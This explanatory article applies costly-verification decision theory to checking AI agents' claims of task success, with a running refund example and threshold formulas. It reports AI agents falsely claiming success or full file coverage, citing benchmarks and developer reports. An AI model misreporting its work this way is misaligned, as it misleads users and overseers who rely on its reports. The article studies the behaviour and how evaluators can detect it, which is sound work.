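# When an evaluator should verify an agent's claim of success instead of judging it from the trace

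## What must an evaluator decide when an agent claims success?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like send emails, edit files, query databases and issue payments. When it stops, it usually reports what it has done, and an evaluator has to decide whether to believe the report. The evaluator may be a support manager, a benchmark's scoring script or the program that assigns rewards during training. Checking what happened takes money or time, so an evaluator with thousands of reports a day cannot check them all. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s under the name of costly verification, mostly with borrowers, taxpayers and employees rather than software.

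Suppose a customer tells an office agent that a jacket arrived torn and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the customer, finds the order, reads the refund policy, and calls the refund tool with the order number and amount. The tool returns a refund identifier, and the agent writes to the customer, "I have issued your refund." The log looks correct, but the customer may not receive the money. *Refund and cancel payments*, a guide for merchants from the payments company Stripe, describes card refunds that stay pending because the merchant's balance is too low. It also describes refunds that the customer's bank cannot process and sends back, which can take up to 30 days, after which the refund's status changes to failed. A log that ended a minute after the call would show none of this, so an evaluator can confirm the refund only by checking the payments database.

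### Claim, trace and environment state

Three things are easily confused and need separate names. The *claim* is the agent's report that it completed the task. The *trace* is the record of the run: messages, tool calls, tool outputs and screenshots. The *environment state* is the actual state of the files, databases or applications after the run, which the trace may not show. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, illustrates the distinction with a flight booking. The agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

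An agent's claim of success can contradict its trace. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the user asks for an update in a private Slack channel, but the channel returns access errors. A bad agent claims that it posted the update anyway. The trace contains these errors, so a careful reader can see from it alone that the claim is false. Similarly, in *RUIBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that control robots, a fresh model recognised most of the agents' false claims as false when it saw only the final frames, which the agent had already received.

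The trace can also contradict the state in either direction, and here careful reading does not help. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call by the action, the response *r*, and the state of the world before and after, *S* and *S′*. Most agent software treats *r* as an accurate account of the change from *S* to *S′*. But a payment request can time out after the server has carried it out. The trace then shows an error even though the customer has the money, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. A compound operation can also be only partly completed and still return a success code.

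Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, distinguish the record from the world and point out that the two need not agree. On one of their benchmarks, where agents fill in a grid such as a weekly meal plan, 1,074 runs ended with the agent declaring itself done. In 393 of those, the grid held a wrong value for which the agent had a success receipt. The receipt was accurate in that the tool had stored the value. On their other benchmark, a set of simulated everyday apps called AppWorld, all 72 successful writes had taken effect in the database, but this doesn't show whether they were the right writes.

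A claim that contradicts the state is a *false success*, meaning that the agent says it completed a task when it did not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes a case even closer to the torn jacket, in which the invoice is still open because the agent never called the refund tool. An evaluator could detect that failure from the trace, because the call would be missing, but could not detect from the trace that a bank had sent the refund back.

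Reports can also omit things the agent did. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examined trials in which an agent had damaged data. In at least 26 of the 616 such trials that ended with a written report, the report missed or denied the change. Another 123 trials ended without a report, nearly all because the agent ran out of turns. Those runs are a separate problem, since the evaluator has no claim to assess.

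The evaluator must decide exactly what has to be true in the database for the task to count as done, and a refund entry is not enough. In the simulated shop of *trajectory-judge* (2026), the refund tool checks only that the order exists, that nobody has refunded it, and that the amount is positive and within the order total, so it will refund an order long past its refund window. In that case the agent's claim is true, the trace is clean, and the entry exists, but the agent has still failed because the policy called for handing the case to a human. The enterprise benchmark has a similar case. The company handbook requires a recorded approval from Finance, but the agent has only the user's word that Finance agreed on a call. Banerjee adds that an agent has also failed if it refunds the right invoice but alters another customer's record.

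Someone has to write down the condition for success. Mansoor and colleagues call it a postcondition, a function *C(S′)* that equals 1 if the final state contains all the expected effects and 0 otherwise. For their invoice task, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount. No one can derive such a condition from the tool call alone, and writing it takes engineering work for each kind of task. For refunds, the condition also needs a date, because an entry marked pending today may change to failed three weeks later.

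### Accept, reject or check

Once the agent claims success, the evaluator can accept the claim, reject it, or check it. A *check* uses extra resources to look beyond the claim and the trace and find out whether the agent completed the task, such as by querying the payments database or having a staff member open the customer's account. Economists call this an audit or verification. Strausz (2005), in *Timing of Verification Procedures*, uses "auditing" for verification after the agent has acted and "monitoring" for verification while it acts. In those terms, the evaluator here is an auditor, and it can use what it has seen of the finished run to decide whether to check.

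Checking an agent's claim with a database query takes little effort in a benchmark. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, compares the database at the end of each conversation with a goal state annotated in advance. A live business has no such goal state on file, so someone must work out what the database ought to contain, get access to it, and perhaps wait for a bank to respond. Verification becomes more expensive still when only a person can judge the result. Anthropic lists human graders as expensive and slow.

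The *false-accept loss*, *A*, is the loss from accepting a failure. The *false-reject loss*, *R*, is the loss from rejecting a success. The *check cost*, *c*, is the loss from running one check, in the same units. *A* covers only the extra harm from believing the claim. For example, a refund that did not go through is a nuisance and has to be redone whether or not anyone believes the claim, so *A* excludes that harm because it does not affect the comparison.

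The running example uses *A* = 100, *R* = 20 and *c* = 5. The units could be euros or points, and multiplying all three values by the same factor doesn't change any decision.

| Evaluator's action | Loss if the agent completed the task | Loss if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | *A* = 100 |
| Reject | *R* = 20 | 0 |
| Check, then give the verdict the check supports | *c* = 5 | *c* = 5 |

The bottom row assumes a check that is never wrong, but real checks make errors. The *pass rate on successes*, *s*, is the probability that a check passes a real success, and the *catch rate on failures*, *t*, is the probability that it fails a real failure. Both equal 1 for a perfect check. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls these rates sensitivity and specificity when the check is a language model that grades answers. The *audit technology*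 is the cost and error rates of all the available checks.

The table doesn't show how likely each column is. That depends on the *success probability*, *p*, which is the evaluator's probability that the agent completed the task, given the claim and the trace, before any check. An evaluator can estimate *p* from the agent's past record or with a *trace judge*, a model or classifier that estimates success from the trace alone. Combining pieces of evidence properly requires Bayes' rule.

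### Bayes' rule on a hundred refunds

Bayes' rule turns the frequency of some evidence among successes and among failures into the probability of success given that evidence:

P(success | evidence) = P(success) × P(evidence | success) ÷ [P(success) × P(evidence | success) + P(failure) × P(evidence | failure)]

Suppose the office agent handles 100 refund requests and completes 80 of them. It claims success in all 80, and also in 10 of the 20 that it fails. So 80 of its 90 claims are true, and the claim by itself gives *p* = 80/90, or about 0.89, compared with 0.80 before the claim. The increase is small because the agent also claims success in half of its failed runs. These figures are invented but realistic. In Advani's airline data, agents succeeded in 1,404 of 1,797 runs and falsely claimed success in about 45% of the failed ones.

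The trace changes *p* even when the customer receives the same sentence. In this example, the payment tool's reply confirms the refund in 72 of the 80 true claims and 2 of the 10 false ones. In the other 8 true claims, the call timed out after the server had processed the refund. In the 2 false claims with a confirmation, a bank later returned the refund. If the trace contains a confirmation, *p* = 72/74, or about 0.97. If it doesn't, there are 8 true claims and 8 false ones, so *p* is 0.5.

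The confirmation appears in 90% of the true claims. That figure is the probability of the confirmation given success, while *p* is the probability of success given the evidence, so it does not follow that *p* = 0.9. The same caution applies to *s* and *t*. A check with *s* = 0.9 passes nine in ten real successes, but that alone does not determine what share of the runs it passes are real successes.

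Strausz uses the same calculation for an employer (the "principal" in economists' language) who sees a project succeed and wonders whether the employee (the "agent") worked or shirked and got lucky. If the employee works with probability *α*, and a shirker's project succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that the employee worked, given that the project succeeded, is *α*/(*α* + (1 − *α*)*q*). With *α* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5, this is again 0.89. Success is therefore as strong a sign of work, when shirkers also succeed half the time, as an agent's claim is of real success when failing agents also make that claim half the time.

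### What the losses stand for

In deployment, *A* is the loss when the company believes the case is closed but the money never arrives, so the customer waits, complains and perhaps disputes the charge. *R* is the staff time spent reopening a finished case, finding the refund in order and closing it again. *R* stays small only if the staff member checks for the refund before paying. If they trust the rejection and send the money by another route, the company refunds the customer twice, and *R* grows to include the price of a jacket. Stripe warns that a bank debit can be refunded twice if a merchant issues a refund while the customer's bank is opening a dispute over the same payment.

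*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the scoring code in simulated robot benchmarks, gives the two errors their own names. A phantom success is credit for a run that does not fulfil the instruction, for example because the robot only passes through the accepted position on its way elsewhere. A silent failure is credit withheld from a run that does fulfil it, because the code rejects a route or end state that the instruction allows. Anthropic reports a similar case in which its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that got the user a better result. Both errors distort the same score, and it is hard to see why one should count five times as much as the other. A benchmark designer might well set *A* and *R* about equal, so the running case fits deployment better than benchmarking.

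In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's verdict becomes the reward, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Accepting a false claim therefore trains the model to make false claims, and rejecting a real success makes it less likely to repeat what worked. The grader in *Agent World Model* (2026), a project that generates artificial training environments, counts a task as completed only if the trajectory shows success and the database confirms it. *A* is probably hardest to estimate here, because the damage recurs in every later run of the trained model.

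### Three purposes of checking

An evaluator may check an agent's claims to correct individual verdicts, to estimate how often the agent succeeds, or to deter false claims. These purposes call for checks in different places.

To correct wrong verdicts, the evaluator would first check the claims where checking is most likely to change a verdict that matters. Among the 90 refund claims, it would check the 16 without a confirmation before the 74 with one, and it would find 8 failures among those 16. But 8 out of 16 greatly overstates how often the agent's claims are false, since the true share is 10 out of 90. A random sample of 16 claims would give an unbiased estimate of that share, but it would contain fewer than two false claims on average, so most of the wrong verdicts would go uncorrected.

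The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, runs separate audit programmes for this reason. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency draws a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year and examines them almost line by line to estimate how much tax goes unreported nationally. Its operational audits go to returns with a high predicted chance of a significant adjustment, and the agency does not use them to estimate the national total. Critics of the random audits object that they burden honest taxpayers and miss areas of known non-compliance. Henderson and colleagues look for a single selection rule that serves both purposes. Such a rule has to keep some randomness and correct for each return's chance of selection.

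*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of schemes in which people grade or nominate one another, notes that the possibility of an audit may be enough to deter misreporting, and that students who do not know which assignments the teacher will audit have reason to be careful with all of them. This deterrence works only if the agent's behaviour responds to the checking policy, as a taxpayer's presumably does. A language model would most likely learn to respond through training, and one that has never encountered the policy in training or in its instructions may not respond to it.

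The economics of deterrence also uses the term *mechanism*. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives Leonid Hurwicz's definition of a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a version in which the message is an agent's report of its own competence. The rule sets the probability of an audit after each possible report and the grade for each combination of report and any audit result.

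*Commitment* is the evaluator's ability to bind itself in advance to a checking policy, even when a given check later looks wasteful. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019), every check later looks wasteful, because in equilibrium the principal never catches anyone lying. Strausz explains that commitment is hard when the policy is random, because neither the agent nor a court can easily tell whether the principal really checked with the promised probability.

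## When is one claim worth checking?

Commitment matters only if the agent reacts to the checking policy. Suppose for now that it doesn't, and that the check is never wrong. The evaluator then has a claim, a success probability *p*, and three options with these expected losses:

- Accept: (1 − *p*)*A*
- Reject: *pR*
- Check: *c*

Each one weights the losses in the evaluator's table by the probability that the agent succeeded, *p*, or failed, 1 − *p*.

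Checking beats rejecting when *c* is less than *pR*, so *p* has to be above *c*/*R*. It beats accepting when *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*A*, so *p* has to be below 1 − *c*/*A*. The evaluator should therefore check when

*c*/*R* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*A*

and should reject below this interval and accept above it. In the running case, with *A* = 100, *R* = 20 and *c* = 5, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.95. Both ends are break-even points. At *p* = 0.25, four checks cost 20 and find, on average, one real success that the evaluator would otherwise have rejected, which saves 20. At *p* = 0.95, twenty checks cost 100 and find one failure on average, which saves 100.

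If checks are too expensive, there is no such interval. The lower end is below the upper end only if *c*/*R* + *c*/*A* is less than 1, which rearranges to

*c* < *AR*/(*A* + *R*)

or about 16.7 in the running case. An evaluator that cannot check at all should accept when *p* is above *A*/(*A* + *R*), here 0.833, and reject otherwise. Exactly at 0.833, accepting and rejecting are equally bad, with an expected loss of 16.7 each. At any other *p*, one of them costs less than that. A check can't save more than the loss it replaces, so 16.7 is the most that anyone should pay for one.

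A check is also most valuable at *p* = 0.833, where it reduces expected loss by 16.7 − 5, or about 11.7. The evaluator is most uncertain about what happened at *p* = 0.5, but a check there saves only 5 because rejecting the claim has an expected loss of 10.

For the 74 refund claims with a confirmation from the payment tool, *p* is about 0.97, so the evaluator accepts them. For the 16 without one, *p* is 0.5, so it checks them. It loses 200 on the two false claims it accepts and spends 80 on checks, for a total of 280. Accepting all 90 claims would cost 1,000, and checking all 90 would cost 450. An evaluator that ignored the traces would put *p* at 0.89 for every claim and check them all.

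### How the stakes move the interval

*A* affects only the upper end of the interval and *R* only the lower end, while a higher *c* pulls both ends inward.

| Case | *A* | *R* | *c* | Check when *p* is between | Check is most valuable at | *c* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running case | 100 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 and 0.95 | 0.833 | 16.7 |
| Much larger refund | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 and 0.995 | 0.980 | 19.6 |
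| Rejection leads to a second payment | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Benchmark with equal losses | 20 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 10 |
| A staff member has to investigate | 100 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.833 | 16.7 |
| The investigation takes longer | 100 | 20 | 20 | never | – | 16.7 |

Raising *A* tenfold moves the upper end only from 0.95 to 0.995, but if an agent is usually right, most of its claims may fall between those two values. The 74 confirmed refunds do, so they would all need checks with the larger *A*. However, the highest worthwhile check cost hardly rises, and it can never exceed *R*, because the evaluator can always reject the claim instead.

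The same evidence can therefore justify different decisions. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to ship a parcel to an address it stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. If the parcel contains routine documents, the agent should send it. If it contains something valuable, the agent should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't. With *p* = 0.72 and the running values of *R* and *c*, confirming becomes worthwhile once the loss from a wrong delivery exceeds 5/0.28, or about 18.

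### A check is worth what it changes

For a perfect check, the saving is

min[(1 − *p*)*A*, *pR*] − *c*

The first term is the expected loss of the better verdict without a check. It is the *value of information*, the improvement in the decision before subtracting the cost of the check. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) splits the benefit of a medical test in the same way, and finds that it peaks where the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating.

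A check has value only if some result would change the evaluator's verdict; reducing uncertainty is not enough. Suppose that *p* = 0.9 and the evaluator will accept the claim whatever the check finds. Before the check, its expected loss is 10. Nine times in ten the check passes and the loss is 0, and one time in ten it fails and the loss is 100. The average is still 10, and the evaluator has also spent resources on the check. Wang and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays the same for any fixed action, and they credit the underlying idea to Howard (1966).

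People do run tests that fail this condition. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) cites studies in which health workers treated patients for malaria even after a negative test. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* (National Academies Press) gives an example in which the test is too weak to change the decision. A patient with typical angina has a 0.90 probability of coronary artery disease, which an exercise test raises to 0.98 or lowers to 0.76. Most doctors would still treat at 0.76, so the test is worthless to them even if it is free. A perfect check fails this condition only if *p* is already 0 or 1, or if the evaluator will ignore the result. Otherwise, only its cost can rule it out.

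The condition needs care when a check covers only part of the task. Suppose a refund counts as done only if the payment arrived and Finance approved it, and each is independently true with probability 0.5, so *p* is 0.25. Confirming the payment alone raises *p* to 0.5, still below the 0.833 needed to accept the claim, so the evaluator would reject it with or without that check. The same holds for confirming the approval alone, so either check is worth nothing on its own. But if each costs 1 and the evaluator runs the second only when the first passes, the pair costs 1.5 on average and avoids an expected loss of 5. Wang and colleagues' system looks two checks ahead for this reason.

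That system, AMV-Guard, decides what to verify before an agent acts, rather than whether to believe its report afterwards, but it selects checks by the same calculation. On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tool-use tasks, it spent about a third less on verification than a fixed policy with the same inputs, and it let 44% of proposed actions proceed, compared with 39% under the fixed policy. On AppWorld it spent 21% less, with slightly lower task success.

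### Where the rule comes from

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient is ill. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, treat without testing. The test is worth doing only when the probability falls between the two.

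Treating a patient corresponds to accepting a claim, so treating a healthy person is a false accept and leaving a sick person untreated is a false reject. UCSF's *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a draft textbook chapter, works through an example of a perfect flu test that costs $10, where needless medication costs $60 and a missed case costs $100 in lost benefit. The test is worth using when the probability of flu is between 10/100, or 10%, and 1 − 10/60, or about 83%. These thresholds are *c*/*R* and 1 − *c*/*A*, though the chapter uses different letters. The chapter measures each loss against the best action in hindsight and calls it "regret". The evaluator's table measures losses the same way, so a correct verdict has zero loss. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the thresholds for a test that can be wrong, which reduce to these two when the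 error rates are zero.

Böttcher and Felder trace part of the calculation to Peirce, who worked out the average profit from tornado forecasts in 1884. They let benefits and harms vary between patients, and point out that Pauker and Kassirer assumed the same ones for every patient. An evaluator should probably let them vary between claims too, since a false claim about a €2,000 refund does more damage than one about a €20 refund.

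Bisoffi and colleagues applied the thresholds to malaria in rural Burkina Faso, where international guidance called for a rapid test before any treatment. They calculated a "maximal test cost", the price at which the two thresholds meet and testing is no longer worthwhile. It plays the same role as *AR*/(*A* + *R*), although their formula also allows for test errors. For children under five in the rainy season, the maximal cost was €0.44, but the test cost €0.71. A feverish child had about a 63% probability of malaria, so it was better to treat without testing. In the dry season, the test was worth its price only for probabilities between 1.0% and 2.8%, and a feverish child's probability was 3.2%.

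Engineers reached a similar rule when they built machines to read printed characters. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a classifier that may decline to classify an item. Engineers call this the reject option, but "reject" here means withholding a decision, which corresponds to checking a claim rather than rejecting it. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) restates the rule, which is to withhold the decision when the probability of the more likely class falls below a threshold. That threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with withholding a decision.

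With two classes and a loss of 1 for either error, the classifier withholds a prediction when the probability lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. This is the evaluator's interval with *A* = *R* = 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only needs to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on. If *c* = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

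Chow also showed how errors fall as the classifier withholds more decisions. An item at the 0.8 threshold has a 20% chance of being wrong, so withholding decisions on 100 more such items prevents about 20 errors. An evaluator could use this to estimate its error rate from the number of claims near each threshold, without checking the ones it accepts, but only if its probabilities are accurate.

### Harm that nobody can undo

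Suppose an agent claims to have copied a company's records to a new server, and accepting the claim means wiping the old one. One response is to make *A* very large. If *A* is 10,000, the evaluator accepts without a check only when *p* is above 0.9995. The rule still works if *A* is infinite. The evaluator then never accepts without a check, and it checks when *p* is above *c*/*R* and otherwise rejects. Wang and colleagues prove a matching result for agents deciding whether to act. With a perfect verifier, checking can remain the best choice however great the harm, provided that the penalty for checking is small enough relative to the penalty for declining.

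A more serious objection is that expected loss counts a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 the same as a certain loss of 100. A company that would not survive the large loss has good reason to treat them differently. It can cap the probability of harm, as Wang and colleagues do alongside their cost calculation. If the cap is 1%, the evaluator cannot accept the confirmed refunds at *p* = 0.97, even though accepting has the lowest expected loss. It checks them instead, because a check costs 5 and rejecting would cost 19.4 on average.

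The check also has to happen before the irreversible step. Once someone has wiped the old server, a check can't bring the records back. If the agent itself deleted them during the run, that loss isn't part of *A*, and a check can prevent only the further harm that comes from not knowing about the deletion.

### Losses that nobody can price

The rule requires *A*, *R* and *c* to be in the same units, but an evaluator may not know how many euros a customer's trust is worth. The UCSF chapter says that putting such losses into common units is usually difficult, and that its formulas are meant to explain the reasoning, not to be used in the clinic.

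The malaria study shows how much a treatment threshold can depend on drug costs and the value placed on a death averted. Counting only deaths, Bisoffi and colleagues found that an adult should receive treatment if the probability of malaria was above 7.1%. When they included the cost of the standard drugs and valued a death averted at €3,150, the threshold rose to 52.5%. When they valued a death averted at €525, the drugs were not worth their cost even for an adult who certainly had malaria.

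The evaluator doesn't need amounts in euros, because only the ratios *A*/*c* and *R*/*c* matter. It can ask how many checks it would be willing to run to avoid one false accept, and a rough answer is often enough. For a confirmed refund, the chance of failure is 2 in 74, or 1 in 37, so a check is worthwhile only if a false accept is worse than running 37 checks. A manager may be able to judge that even without being able to put a price on trust.

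Instead of assigning values to errors and checks, the evaluator can limit how often it checks. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a classifier that chooses its thresholds to satisfy two limits on how often it may withhold a decision, without using class probabilities or how harmful each error is. This is practical when an organisation knows how many cases its staff can handle, though it then has the separate problem of allocating a fixed number of checks. Setting a limit still involves a value judgement, because an organisation that stops when one more check would prevent a false accept has decided that preventing it isn't worth another check.

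### A success probability that is wrong

*p* is *calibrated* if claims given a probability of 0.9, for example, are true about 90% of the time. Miscalibration does damage only when it moves *p* across a threshold. Suppose a trace judge assigns 0.97 to a group of claims of which only 90% are true. The evaluator accepts them, expecting to lose 3 per claim, but loses 10 on average, when checking would have limited the loss to 5. If 96% of the claims are true, the judge is still overconfident, but accepting them is still the right decision.

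*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. On remote-sensing images that combined data from several sensors, these separate thresholds did better than Chow's single threshold. An evaluator with a record of past checks could similarly choose the two cut-offs that would have produced the lowest loss on that record, instead of calculating them from the costs. Or it could correct the probabilities. Wang and colleagues use a model's stated confidence as one input to a statistical model, alongside features such as the age and source of a memory, and calibrate the output on held-out data.

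Being unsure about *p* is less harmful than being biased about it. The losses from accepting and rejecting change linearly with *p*, so an evaluator that thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.94 or 1.00 should act as if *p* were 0.97.

If the evaluator has no record and no reason to trust its estimate of *p*, it can still check, because a check costs the same whatever *p* is. In the running case, the largest possible loss is 100 from accepting, 20 from rejecting and 5 from checking. But checking all 90 refund claims costs 170 more than accepting the confirmed ones and checking the rest, so it would be worth spending up to 170 to find out how often each kind of claim is true.

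## How far can claims and traces be trusted?

An evaluator can estimate *p* first from the agent's claim and then from the trace. In the refund example, the agent claimed success in half of its failed runs, and a confirmation from the payment tool separated most of the true claims from the false ones. Real agents vary widely in how often they claim success after failing and in how well their traces separate true claims from false ones.

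### How often a claim of success is false

Advani looked for false successes in 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with airline, retail and telecom tasks. Like τ-bench, it scores runs by the final database, so Advani could identify 1,730 failures without relying on the agent's own words. Advani then matched the agent's closing message in each failed run against two lists of text patterns. The first list covers phrases of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and the second covers refusals, transfers to a human, and open questions such as "shall I proceed". A failure counted as a false success if its message matched only the first list, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human labels agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of a sample of 200 clear cases.

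AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" into a status field when they finish, so text patterns aren't needed to identify their claims. Advani excluded all runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that never wrote "fail". In 1,425 of the 1,879 remaining failed runs (75.8%), the agent had claimed success.

On τ²-bench, false successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail domains but only 3% in telecom. In telecom tasks, the simulated customer can verify the state independently, which may discourage false claims or expose them early. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this and it had just 15 false successes.

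These percentages are shares of failures, but the evaluator needs the share of claims that are false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Advani's counts give a rough estimate, shown in the table, if we assume that every successful τ²-bench run ended with a claim of success. The last column applies the running case, where a check is worthwhile when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.95.

| Setting | Failures that came with a claim of success | Claims of success that were false | *p* after a claim | Best action on the claim alone |
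|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 45% | 11% | 0.89 | Check |
| τ²-bench, retail | 47% | 12% | 0.88 | Check |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 3% | 0.4% | 0.996 | Accept |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 76% | 71% | 0.29 | Check |

Across all of τ²-bench, agents claimed success in 36% of their failures, but only about 7% of their success claims were false, because they completed 82% of their tasks. Counting the ambiguous endings as claims would raise the 7% to 11%. On AppWorld the two shares are close because successes were rare. The agents there ran on older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so 0.29 is a poor estimate for a current agent.

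The rates also vary between models. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did so in 79%. Advani found that in its longer reasoning, the model tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had. An evaluator therefore can't take *p* from another agent's record, and probably not from another kind of task either.

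If an agent claims success every time, the claim doesn't change *p*. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a small pilot in which an agent repeatedly revised a product that simulated users then tried. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. An evaluator that knew these rates would have put *p* at 0.44 both before and after reading the agent's claim.

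### Reports of work the agent skipped

An agent's report of what it did can also be false, regardless of the final result. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. The tasks are planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. The tools work, the files fit into every model's context window, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped the review.

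Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools. A script worked out from the transcript which files each agent had seen. The standard was lenient, because a file counted as touched if a single line unique to it had reached the agent or a subagent (another agent to which it delegates work).

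The agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of these 774 incomplete reviews, 409 explicitly claimed full coverage, 213 did not mention the gap, and 152 admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and these groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models within a family were no more honest about their gaps. When the prompt required subagents, more runs covered every file, but 83–100% of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

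Even if all 366 complete reviews had claimed to be complete, 409 of the 775 claims, or 53%, would have been false. That is far higher than the 7% on τ²-bench, but Smyth and colleagues designed their tasks to require tedious reading, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 53% is a reason to be wary of claims that a long review is complete, but it would be a mistake to use it as *p* for refunds.

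Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, so even from these agents, a claim of full coverage is some evidence of better work than an admitted gap. But a true claim doesn't prove that the review was good, because an agent can touch a file without reading all of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

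An evaluator can easily catch this kind of false report with a script that compares the trace's list of opened files with the list of files to review. The script needs no access to the environment. It is harder to establish whether the agent understood the files it opened.

Developers have found the same problem in their own models. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on its Claude 5 models, in which the company measures false claims of completion and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass a subagent's claims to the user without verifying them. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. OpenAI had earlier traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that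 change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may have helped with impossible tasks, but it evidently did not carry over to long but feasible ones.

### Trace judges in 2025

Judging success from the whole trace should be more reliable than accepting the agent's claim. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language-model judges on traces from web tasks. The benchmark contains 1,302 runs by four agents, and experts labelled each run after reviewing its screenshots, actions and reasoning.

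No judge had a precision above 70%. *Precision* is the share of runs passed by a judge that actually succeeded, so it is the value of *p* after a judge passes a run. In the running case, 0.70 is well inside the interval for checking. *Recall*, the share of successful runs that the judge passed, was higher, at 83% for the best judge, GPT-4o.

Lù and colleagues also examined the judge's errors. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had found the right item, and the judge, which had no screenshot, repeated the agent's account. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this too. In a third run, the user asked the agent to buy cereal and the agent only put it in the cart, but the judge described a purchase. In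 the first two cases, the judge took the agent's claim from its reasoning, so it was in effect counting the same evidence twice.

The benchmarks' own scoring rules had the opposite fault, recognising only 55.9% of the real successes, although their precision was 83.8%. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

### Picking false claims from true ones

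A harder test leaves out the failures that the agent admits. Advani did this on τ²-bench by asking whether judges could tell false successes from true ones, which is the evaluator's problem once it has received a claim of success. Advani measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on where the evaluator sets its threshold or on how common false successes are.

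Advani tested five judge models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with five sets of instructions. The highest score was 0.640, from Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was removed. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, and Sonnet 4.5 then scored 0.632. A careful reader should be able to settle many of these cases by comparing the expected actions with the actual tool calls, so the low score seems to come more from weak reading than from missing evidence.

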